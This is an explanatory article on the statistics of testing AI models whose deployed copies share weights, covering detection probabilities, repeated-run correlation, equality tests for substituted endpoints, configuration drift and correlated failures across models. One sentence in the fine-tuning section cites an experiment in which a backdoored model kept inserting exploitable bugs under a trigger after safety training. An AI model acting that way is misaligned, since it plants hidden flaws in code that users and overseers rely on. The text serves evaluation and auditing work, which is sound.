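# Sampled testing of AI models when every copy shares the same flaws

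## What a test samples when every copy has the same flaw

Sampled testing of an AI model means running it on a limited set of inputs, judging the outputs, and inferring how it will behave on the far larger set it will receive in use. Developers, auditors and regulators depend on it because nobody can try every question a user might type into a chatbot, or every street scene a driverless car might come across. Much of the statistics comes from factory inspection, where an inspector examines some items from a batch and infers the condition of the rest.

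Sampling a fleet of AI models differs from sampling a batch of goods because the models can all have the same weights. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. To serve many users at once, a company loads the same weights onto many machines, and each running instance is a *copy*. If the copies match, a defect in the weights of one is a defect in all of them, so examining more copies is a poor way to look for it.

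In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration told medical device manufacturers that the quality of hardware depends heavily on how a factory makes it, whereas it is easy to make thousands of copies of a program that work exactly like the original. The hard part is getting the original right. The agency also warned that software takes different paths for different inputs, so a defect can stay hidden until long after the product reaches the market.

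### Copies, flaws and triggers

A *shared flaw* is a defect that every copy has because it lies in the weights or design they share. A *unit-specific flaw*, such as a manufacturing fault or a fault in one group of servers, is present in only some copies.

Most flaws cause failures only on certain kinds of input or in certain situations, which we call the *trigger*. For example, if a medical chatbot sometimes misreads doses written in micrograms, a tester who asks it only about doses in milligrams will never see the flaw.

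How much such a flaw matters depends on how often its trigger turns up, and that depends on who is asking. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs the model meets in real use (reliability engineers call it the operational profile). The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that one query drawn from a stated distribution ends in a failure. Written out,

p = Σ D(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, D(x) is the share of queries that consist of input x, and e(x) is the elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when it answers x once. Suppose microgram questions make up 1 in 1,000 of a hospital's queries and the chatbot gets 1 in 20 of them wrong. Then p is 1 in 20,000. Put the same chatbot in front of schoolchildren, with microgram questions at 1 in 100,000, and p drops to 1 in 2 million. The weights haven't changed at all, which is why a failure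 probability means nothing until someone has named the distribution.

It helps to picture every possible test as a cell in a grid, with copies down the side and inputs along the top.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Copy B | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Copy C | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |
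| Copy D | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Copy E | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

Copy C runs on a server with faulty memory, a unit-specific flaw that fills a row with failures. Input 5 triggers a flaw in the weights, which fills a column. A tester can find the bad row with almost any input, provided they test the right copy, but finding the bad column takes the right input on any copy. In practice, a server fault may show only under heavy load, which leaves part of its row clean, and a model that answers with some randomness leaves gaps in the column. Even then, effort spent on one search does little to help the other.

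Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because its driving software could take them into closed construction zones on freeways. The recall filing published by NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, lists the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect as 100%. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. All the vehicles had the flaw, but only a handful had a recorded incident in the conditions that trigger it. The May filing from NHTSA (2026) also lists 100%, for 3,791 vehicles whose flaw was triggered by flooded roads with higher speed limits.

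### Sampling units: the nuclear stockpile rule

The US nuclear arsenal is a clear example of sampling by rows. The United States has not exploded a warhead in a test since September 1992, and its weapons laboratories check the stockpile by withdrawing warheads and taking them apart. They can't do this to every warhead, because some questions need destructive tests, and parts tested that way cannot return to service (Coggeshall 2021, *Weapons surveillance*).

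The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* gives the goal of warhead sampling as 90 percent confidence, renewed every two years, of detecting any flaw that affects at least 10 percent of the warheads of a given type. To meet it, the laboratories draw 22 warheads at random from each type with 500 or more, and 21 from each smaller type. Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview* describes the same programme as sampling 11 weapons a year from each of nine types, about 100 in all.

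The arithmetic takes three steps. If 10 percent of the warheads have the flaw, one random draw misses it with probability 0.9. Two draws both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Twenty-two draws all miss it with probability 0.9^22 = 0.098, so the chance of drawing at least one flawed warhead is

1 − 0.9^22 = 0.902, or about 90%.

Multiplying 0.9 by itself is correct only if each warhead goes back into the stock before the next draw. Because the warheads aren't put back, Darby pointed out in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability*, the correct calculation is the hypergeometric one, which counts the ways to choose n units from a stock of N without including any of the D defective ones. The difference is negligible for large stocks but not for small ones. If 20 units in a stock of 200 are defective, 21 draws have a 90.4% chance of including at least one of them, while the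 simple formula gives 89.1%.

Accounts of the rule differ in their numbers but not in their reasoning. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, described it as "90-10-2" in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, and said 13 weapons of each type are sampled a year. That gives 26 weapons in two years and a 94% chance of detection. Fernandez (2011), in *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero*, called it "90-10-3", with a window of just under three years.

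The rule depends heavily on its 10% figure. If a flaw affects only 1% of warheads, 22 draws have just a 20% chance of including a flawed one. The Sandia paper *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items* gives a similar example, in which 25 clean units from a stock of 500 give 93% confidence that no more than 10% are defective, but only 23% confidence that no more than 1% are. According to the paper, all such figures hold only if the test recognises a defective unit when one is drawn.

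When every warhead has the flaw, the first one sampled is certain to have it, and the other 21 draws add nothing to the chance of having a flawed warhead on the bench. The remaining uncertainty is whether anyone tests it under the conditions that bring the flaw out. The stockpile programme does vary the test conditions. The Sandia Lab News overview describes tests of alternative fuzing options, tests at the hottest and coldest temperatures in the design range, and flights with the nuclear payload removed. The explosive tests of earlier decades varied the conditions much less. There were more than 1,000 of them, but the National Academies concluded that this was too few to cover the range of specified conditions for each design.

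The Waymo fleet shows how checking a random sample of copies can miss a flaw that every copy shares. Suppose that each of the 13 recorded incidents had involved a different vehicle, and that an inspector had drawn 22 vehicles at random and searched their records for any drive into a closed construction zone. The inspector would have had about a 7% chance of finding one, and would most likely have reported that all 22 vehicles were clean even though every one had the defect.

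### Twenty-two copies and one input

If the 22 warheads were instead 22 copies of a language model, each given the same input, their answers could differ, because most deployed models pick each word partly at random. The operator controls the degree of randomness with a setting called temperature. But the differences come from the random draws, so asking one copy 22 times would supply the same information as asking 22 copies once. If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, the first answer would determine the other 21.

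How much information is that? Statisticians use the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the variation in pass-or-fail results that comes from differences between inputs, as opposed to differences between runs on one input. At ρ = 1 all runs on an input agree. At ρ = 0 the choice of input makes no difference and every run is as good as a fresh test. In between, N runs on the same input are worth

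N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, applied this formula to seven open-weight models that judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item. On the balanced half-right, half-wrong set of items, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried the information of between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

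Programming tasks give much the same picture. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, and the median ρ was 0.744. Put that into the formula with N = 22:

22 / (1 + 21 × 0.744) = 1.3.

So 22 copies count as about one and a third independent tests. Adding more copies barely helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.34 here. Zhou and colleagues found the same median figure for the largest factor by which unlimited repetition could cut the variance of a model's score. They measured it at a low temperature, and a higher temperature would leave more random variation for repetition to average out.

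Agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, are less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question and found values of ρ from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and multi-step reasoning. The lowest value came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, on the hardest questions. At ρ = 0.304, 22 runs are worth about three tests.

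These figures describe how precisely repeated runs estimate an average score. Repeated runs also help a tester find rare failures. If a particular input makes the model fail 5% of the time, a single run will probably miss the failure, but 22 runs will show at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^22 = 68%. Repetition can only reveal failures on inputs the tester has already chosen, though, and a tester who wants to know the average usually learns more from new inputs. Mustahsan and colleagues worked out a case with 400 runs in which differences between questions account for five times as much variance as differences between runs. Using 100 questions with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten questions with 40 runs each.

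### Independent and shared defects

The grid is also relevant to how much damage to expect. A 1% chance of a defect can apply to 1,000 copies in two ways. Each copy can have its own independent 1% chance, as separately manufactured units might, or all 1,000 can come from one design that has a 1% chance of a defect.

| | Independent defects | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defective copies | 10 | 10 |
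| Chance that no copy is defective | 0.99^1000 = 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are defective | effectively zero | 1% |
| Usual outcome | between 1 and 20 defective | none defective |

The average number of defects is the same in both cases, but the risks differ. An operator with independent defects will almost certainly have some, and can plan for about ten by keeping spares and replacing units as they fail. An operator with a shared design will usually have no defects, but has a 1% chance of a defect in every copy. Inspecting more copies doesn't help estimate that chance. With independent units, inspecting enough of them shows the defect rate, but a fleet with a single design is only one draw, however many copies it contains, so counting copies can't show whether the chance was 1% or 20%.

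Backup copies also lose most of their value. Suppose three copies vote on each decision. If each has an independent 1% chance of being defective, the probability that at least two are defective is 0.03%. If all three share a design, the probability is 1%. The vote may even mislead, since agreement among the three looks like confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this hazard in teams of AI agents built on the same model, where one hostile prompt or unusual case can trigger the same failure in all the agents and their consensus is mistaken for reliability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same concern about agents from different companies, because few developers can afford to train a leading model and many agents will run on the same few models.

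A shared flaw both helps and hurts testers. It helps because evidence from any copy counts for all of them. A failure in one copy is a failure in the design, and a fleet's operator can pool what every copy encounters in use. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) made a related point about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Critics compare employers who all use one screening algorithm to farmers who plant a single crop and risk losing the whole harvest. Hedden and Raghavan distrust the analogy, partly because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithms fill them, and they note that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate. Their argument about detection also applies to a flawed chatbot or robotaxi, but their argument about jobs doesn't, because the number of failures isn't fixed.

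Repairs benefit in the same way. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded stretch of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the whole fleet of nearly 3,800 vehicles had an interim software update by the end of that day.

When every copy has the same flaw, a flaw the tests miss goes out everywhere at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that one fault in a general-purpose model can spread to every application that depends on it, including products in healthcare, finance and education. Waymo's closed-lane problem shows how disruptive a shared flaw can be even within one company. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway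 lanes and police hand signals. California had already barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). If only a few cars had been faulty, Waymo could have parked those and kept the rest on the road.

### The running example: one failure in 50,000 queries

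Take a model that answers 10 million queries a day. Before release its developer tested it on 10,000 inputs chosen to resemble real use. The model has a shared flaw that shows on 1 query in 50,000, so p = 0.00002, and users meet

10,000,000 × 0.00002 = 200 failures a day,

or one about every seven minutes.

If a model fails on 1 input in 50,000, a test of 10,000 inputs contains 0.2 failures on average. Live traffic reaches 10,000 queries in under a minute and a half. If 1,000 copies share that traffic equally, each answers 10,000 queries a day, the same number as the test, and fails about once in five days. An engineer who watched one copy for a day would know roughly as much as the developer did before release, and would probably have seen no failures.

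A failure rate of 1 in 50,000 could arise in at least two ways. The trigger might appear in 1 query in 50,000 and cause a failure every time, or it might appear in 1 query in 5,000 and cause a failure one time in ten. Users see 200 failures a day either way. In the first case, the developer's 10,000 test inputs most likely contain no triggers. In the second, they contain two on average, so running the inputs repeatedly could reveal the failure.

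Suppose the test set contains no inputs that trigger the flaw, and the developer runs the full set on all 1,000 copies. This produces 10 million answers, as many as a day of real use. The test finds no failures from this flaw, although a day of real use contains about 200.

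## Checking that the tested model is the deployed model

The developer in that example could treat 1,000 copies as one because the copies matched. Somebody has to check that they do, and comparing weights is not enough, because the answers users get also depend on the operator's instructions, the tools and memory the model can use, and the software and chips that run it. A test on one copy counts for the others only if the weights and all of these other parts match.

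| Component | How a mismatch arises | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A provider updates the model, or sends some requests to a cheaper one | Different answers, sometimes in only a fraction of requests |
| Numerical precision | A provider stores the weights with fewer bits (quantization) to save money | Slight changes in wording, and more errors on hard tasks |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Testers query the bare model, or someone edits the prompt after the tests | Changes in tone, length or quality in every conversation |
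| Tools | The test setup offers different tools, or simulated ones | The model picks another tool or calls it wrongly |
| Memory | Testers use short, fresh sessions, while users return to long ones | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Sampling settings | A provider applies its own defaults for randomness or reasoning effort | More or less varied answers, or weaker reasoning |
| Filters | Testers bypass the filters that screen inputs and outputs in the product | Users meet refusals that testers never saw |
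| Serving software | Different chips run different code, or a router picks the wrong server | Intermittent errors on some servers only |

Even well-matched copies differ a little. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order changes with the load on the server. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input through the same model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different outputs. A tester therefore has to check whether two copies differ by more than this noise.

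Many deployed models differ from the version that was tested. Karvonen and colleagues mention that some companies' versions of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

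### Anthropic's server bugs

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three infrastructure bugs. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and two of the bugs affected only TPUs.

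The first bug was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

The second was a misconfiguration of TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third was a fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic did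 not say what share of requests either TPU bug affected.

These flaws, the bad rows of the earlier grid, affected only some copies, so sampling more copies does help here. If each request is routed independently, the chance that 100 requests include at least one misrouted request is 1 − (1 − share)^100, where share is the fraction of requests that are misrouted.

| Where the requests went | Share misrouted | Chance that 100 requests include one |
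|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, from August 5 | 0.8% | 55% |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | almost 100% |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 16% |
| Google Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 0.04% |

A tester who used only Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the problem. So would one who sent all 100 requests in a single conversation. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so that tester's chance of reaching a bad server was close to 0.8%. Even a tester who reached one might have missed the problem, because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. This is part of why Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation. The company has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

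### Comparing a served model with reference weights

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare its answers with those of a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models several times and calculates

D = S(reference, reference) + S(served, served) − 2 × S(reference, served).

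S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two served answers also agree at 20, and a reference answer and a served answer agree at 14. Then D = 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If the models are the same, D should be close to zero. To allow for chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the reference and served groups many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

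With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker when the models differed only in having 32-bit or 16-bit weights. It caught complete swaps between models every time, except within Meta's Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and the test flagged 11.

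Partial substitution is harder to catch because a provider that sends one request in ten to another model still returns genuine answers to the other nine. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), detecting a 1% share of substituted requests takes about ten times as many requests as detecting a 10% share if the substitute often gives answers that the claimed model almost never gives. It takes about 100 times as many if the two models give the same answers at similar rates.

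Honest providers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and penalties on repeated words, usually without saying so, and an audit that treats every such choice as fraud raises false alarms. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that allows for these choices. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, and adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch, which accounts for much of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still look very unusual and compares the count with what honest configurations produce.

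The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. The table gives the detection rates when an earlier Qwen release from an outside provider replaced Qwen3.8-27B, and when a sibling model that is cheaper to run replaced Gemma-4-31B.

| Claimed model and type of request | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
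| Qwen, typical user requests | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, typical user requests | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When it allowed for the same honest variation, an adapted version of the 2024 test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The newer method's audit of typical user requests also almost never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the earlier Qwen release came from its developer's own platform.

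Other methods suit different kinds of access:

- Auditors who can query the official model can use obscure facts that it answers the same way every time, even wrongly. With this method Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, caught all 155 substitutions they tried, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In simulations they detected 95% of cases in which 15% of requests went to another model. They also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints run by resellers.
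- Customers who want to know whether a model has changed since last month can use inputs on which two next words are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the model tips the balance. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 endpoints. It cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that needed only the model's outputs.
- Auditors who hold the weights and know the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws, can predict the output almost word for word. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched, and that 300 tokens were enough to tell 4-bit quantization from normal serving almost perfectly.
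- For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often the served model and the reference choose each tool.

Passing any of these tests is weak evidence about rare flaws. If the served model has a flaw that the reference lacks and that appears on 1 query in 50,000, a sample of 250 answers will almost certainly miss it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, points out that a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. It adds that safety researchers who measure harmfulness through an unverified endpoint may be testing a different model from the one named in their study.

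### Testing the configuration users get

An equality test can detect changes only in the parts of a system that its reference covers. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products built around the model. The API, which gives developers direct access to the model, was unaffected, so comparing it with the reference weights would not have revealed the problem.

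One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Tests that use only fresh sessions can't trigger that bug. The third change was a line in the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build instead of the version it uses to test new features.

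Sometimes published results describe a configuration that outsiders can't use. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and opens to app developers. Apple's technical report covers a private version with an added component for particular tasks, such as summarising, but developers get the general model without that component.

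On 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, the developers' version confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. It also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18%), and Apple's more permissive filter setting made no real difference. Three other small models refused none of the texts, but Pandey and colleagues ran them on hosted servers and not on a device, so the comparison isn't exact. They also had no access to Apple's private version, which may fail just as often. But a developer who relied on Apple's figures would have no measurement of the model in their own app.

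### Fine-tuned versions, successors and other vendors' models

Whether a test result carries over to the deployed model depends on the sense in which the two models are the same. The online essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes models with identical weights from models that only share a pretraining run, the long first stage of training. It also distinguishes outputs by whether they came from the same context, memory or training incentives. A clean result applies to the deployed model only if its weights are identical to the tested model's and its context and memory match. A flaw found in testing may also be present in models that are less closely related, because related models can inherit flaws.

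Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can leave an old flaw in place. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to insert exploitable bugs under a trigger condition kept doing so after safety training. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects far from the training examples. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. Because a fine-tuned model may keep the original's flaws and gain others, a clean result for the original has to count for less when assessing the fine-tuned version, and the same applies to successor models.

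Models from different vendors don't share weights, but they often share training data. To measure how far their mistakes overlap, researchers have to subtract the overlap expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1% even if their errors are unrelated, which makes 82% agreement. A standard measure, called error consistency, is

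k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, k = (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to use the probability each model gives to each answer and to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement. They found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Similarity also affects testers who use one model to grade another, because the graders in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

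In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, using 38 models and ten sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, so the overlap was above chance but far from complete.

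Engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea by having 27 programmers at two universities each independently write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

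In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They paired five agent systems with 23 models in total and had each pairing write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 random tests, and these 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times. This happened 429 times, 3.7 times as many.

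Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions in the specification. Both involve finding the smallest circle that encloses three points, and many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

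Majority voting still helped when Ron and colleagues applied it to every possible group of three programs, reducing the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar partial benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30%.

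These results justify trying any input that breaks one model on its relatives and competitors, but a clean result for one model doesn't justify assuming that the others are sound. In the 2026 replication, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Someone who had tested one of those and assumed that the rest were sound would have been wrong about 21 of the other 47. The 200-test screen couldn't have reliably separated the flawed programs from the ones that never failed, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time. The correlations between language models come from questions that models often get wrong, so they don't show how often two vendors' models share a flaw that appears once in 50,000 queries.

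### What to record

A tester who wants to tie a result to a deployed version should keep the following with it:

- the model's exact version name and, if the tester holds the weights, a cryptographic hash of the files (a short code that changes if any part of them changes)
- the numerical precision of the weights and of the calculations
- the full system prompt, including any text the product adds
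- each tool's name, description and version, and whether it was live or simulated
- how the product stores and trims memory, and how long the test sessions ran and sat idle
- temperature, reasoning effort, length limits, repetition penalties and random seed, with a note of which settings the tester chose and which the provider supplied
- the version and settings of every filter, and whether it was on
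- the provider, endpoint, region, type of chip, serving software and app build, as far as the provider discloses them
- the date and time of each run, and the number of separate sessions
- every input and raw output, plus repeated answers to a small fixed set of prompts, so that someone can run an equality test later
- the result of any equality test already run, with the number of requests, the false-alarm rate and the smallest share of substituted requests it could reliably detect
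- every change to the configuration since the test, and which tests the developer repeated afterwards

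## Calculating the chance of detection

Once a tester knows that the tested configuration is the one users get, the next step is to work out how likely a given number of tests is to reveal a flaw. The calculation is the warhead one with inputs in place of warheads. If each query fails with probability p, n independent draws from the deployment distribution all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of detection is

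1 − (1 − p)^n.

The model in the running example fails on 1 query in 50,000, and its developer ran 10,000 tests:

1 − 0.99998^10,000 = 0.18.

The model fails 200 times a day in use, but the developer had an 18% chance of finding the flaw in testing.

To plan a test, the tester chooses η, the chance of missing the flaw that they are willing to accept, and solves (1 − p)^n = η for n. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

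n ≈ ln(1/η) / p.

For 95% detection η is 0.05, and ln(20) is about 3, so n is about 3 × 50,000 = 150,000.

| Tests | Average number of failures (n × p) | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 34,700 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 150,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 230,000 | 4.6 | 99% |

The chance of detecting a flaw depends only on n × p, the expected number of failures, so a flaw that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as many tests to detect with the same probability. If the expected number of failures is one, the tests still miss the flaw 37% of the time.

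IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a table based on the same arithmetic. At 99% confidence, the lowest of its four safety levels requires 460 failure-free demands (occasions on which the system has to act), and the highest requires 460,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table to criticize it. Its main objection is that p may change from one test to the next. A program whose counter overflows at 65,536 can pass 65,535 tests in a row and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February and was started on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours without trouble, then fail on 29 February 2020.

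They also reject treating a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because the short runs give no evidence about the second hour. Short tests have the same limitation for chatbots and agents whose behaviour changes over a long session. A tester can deal with much of this problem by making the whole session the unit of testing, so that n is the number of sessions drawn from real use and p is the chance that a session contains a failure. This doesn't help with a trigger that has yet to occur in real use, such as a future date.

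### What a clean result rules out

In practice the tester doesn't know p, and has to work backwards from the result. A clean result would be surprising if p were large, so the question is how large p could be before a clean result became less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day at 10 million daily queries. The true figure in the running example is 200, so the clean result is compatible with a model that fails 15 times as often as the real one, and also with one that never fails.

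The usual textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), doesn't work here because the observed rate p̂ is zero. The formula then gives a margin of zero, which would wrongly imply that 10,000 clean tests prove the model perfect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces warnings about this mistake to emergency medicine in the 1990s, where doctors had to estimate the risk of complications they had not yet seen.

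The "95%" describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that a particular model is safe. Suppose 100 developers each have a model that fails on slightly more than 3 queries in 10,000, and each runs 10,000 tests. About five of them will see no failures and wrongly conclude that p is below 0.03%. The method limits the chance of this mistake to about 5%, but that doesn't mean 95% of clean results are right. In this example all five are wrong, because every model's p is above 0.03%. To turn the bound into a probability that a model is safe, a tester also needs a prior belief about p.

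Another mistake is to treat the bound as the true value. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, called this "dangerously misleading". If someone is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the remaining 1% covers every failure rate from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure, and the bound gives no information about where in that range the true rate might lie.

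Results split by category need wider bounds. Suppose the 10,000 inputs fall into 20 categories of 500 each, and no failures are found in any of them. The bound for each category is 3/500, or 0.6%. But each of the 20 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the tester divides 0.05 by 20. Since ln(20/0.05) is about 6, the bound for each category becomes 6/500, or 1.2%.

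### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which n tests would produce k or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. A spreadsheet will solve it with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean result.

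| Failures in 10,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.063% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% | 17,000 |

Many statistics packages give a two-sided interval instead, which also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit after a clean result is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n, so a report has to state which kind it uses. The lower limit is often of little help with rare flaws because, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it is usually zero unless the sample is very large.

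### Graders that miss failures

A failure that nobody recognises counts as a pass. If the grader recognises a share s of real failures, each test reveals a failure with probability s × p, and s × p replaces p in every formula:

- the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − sp)^n
- the number of tests needed is about ln(1/η) / (sp)
- the upper bound after a clean result is about 3/(sn).

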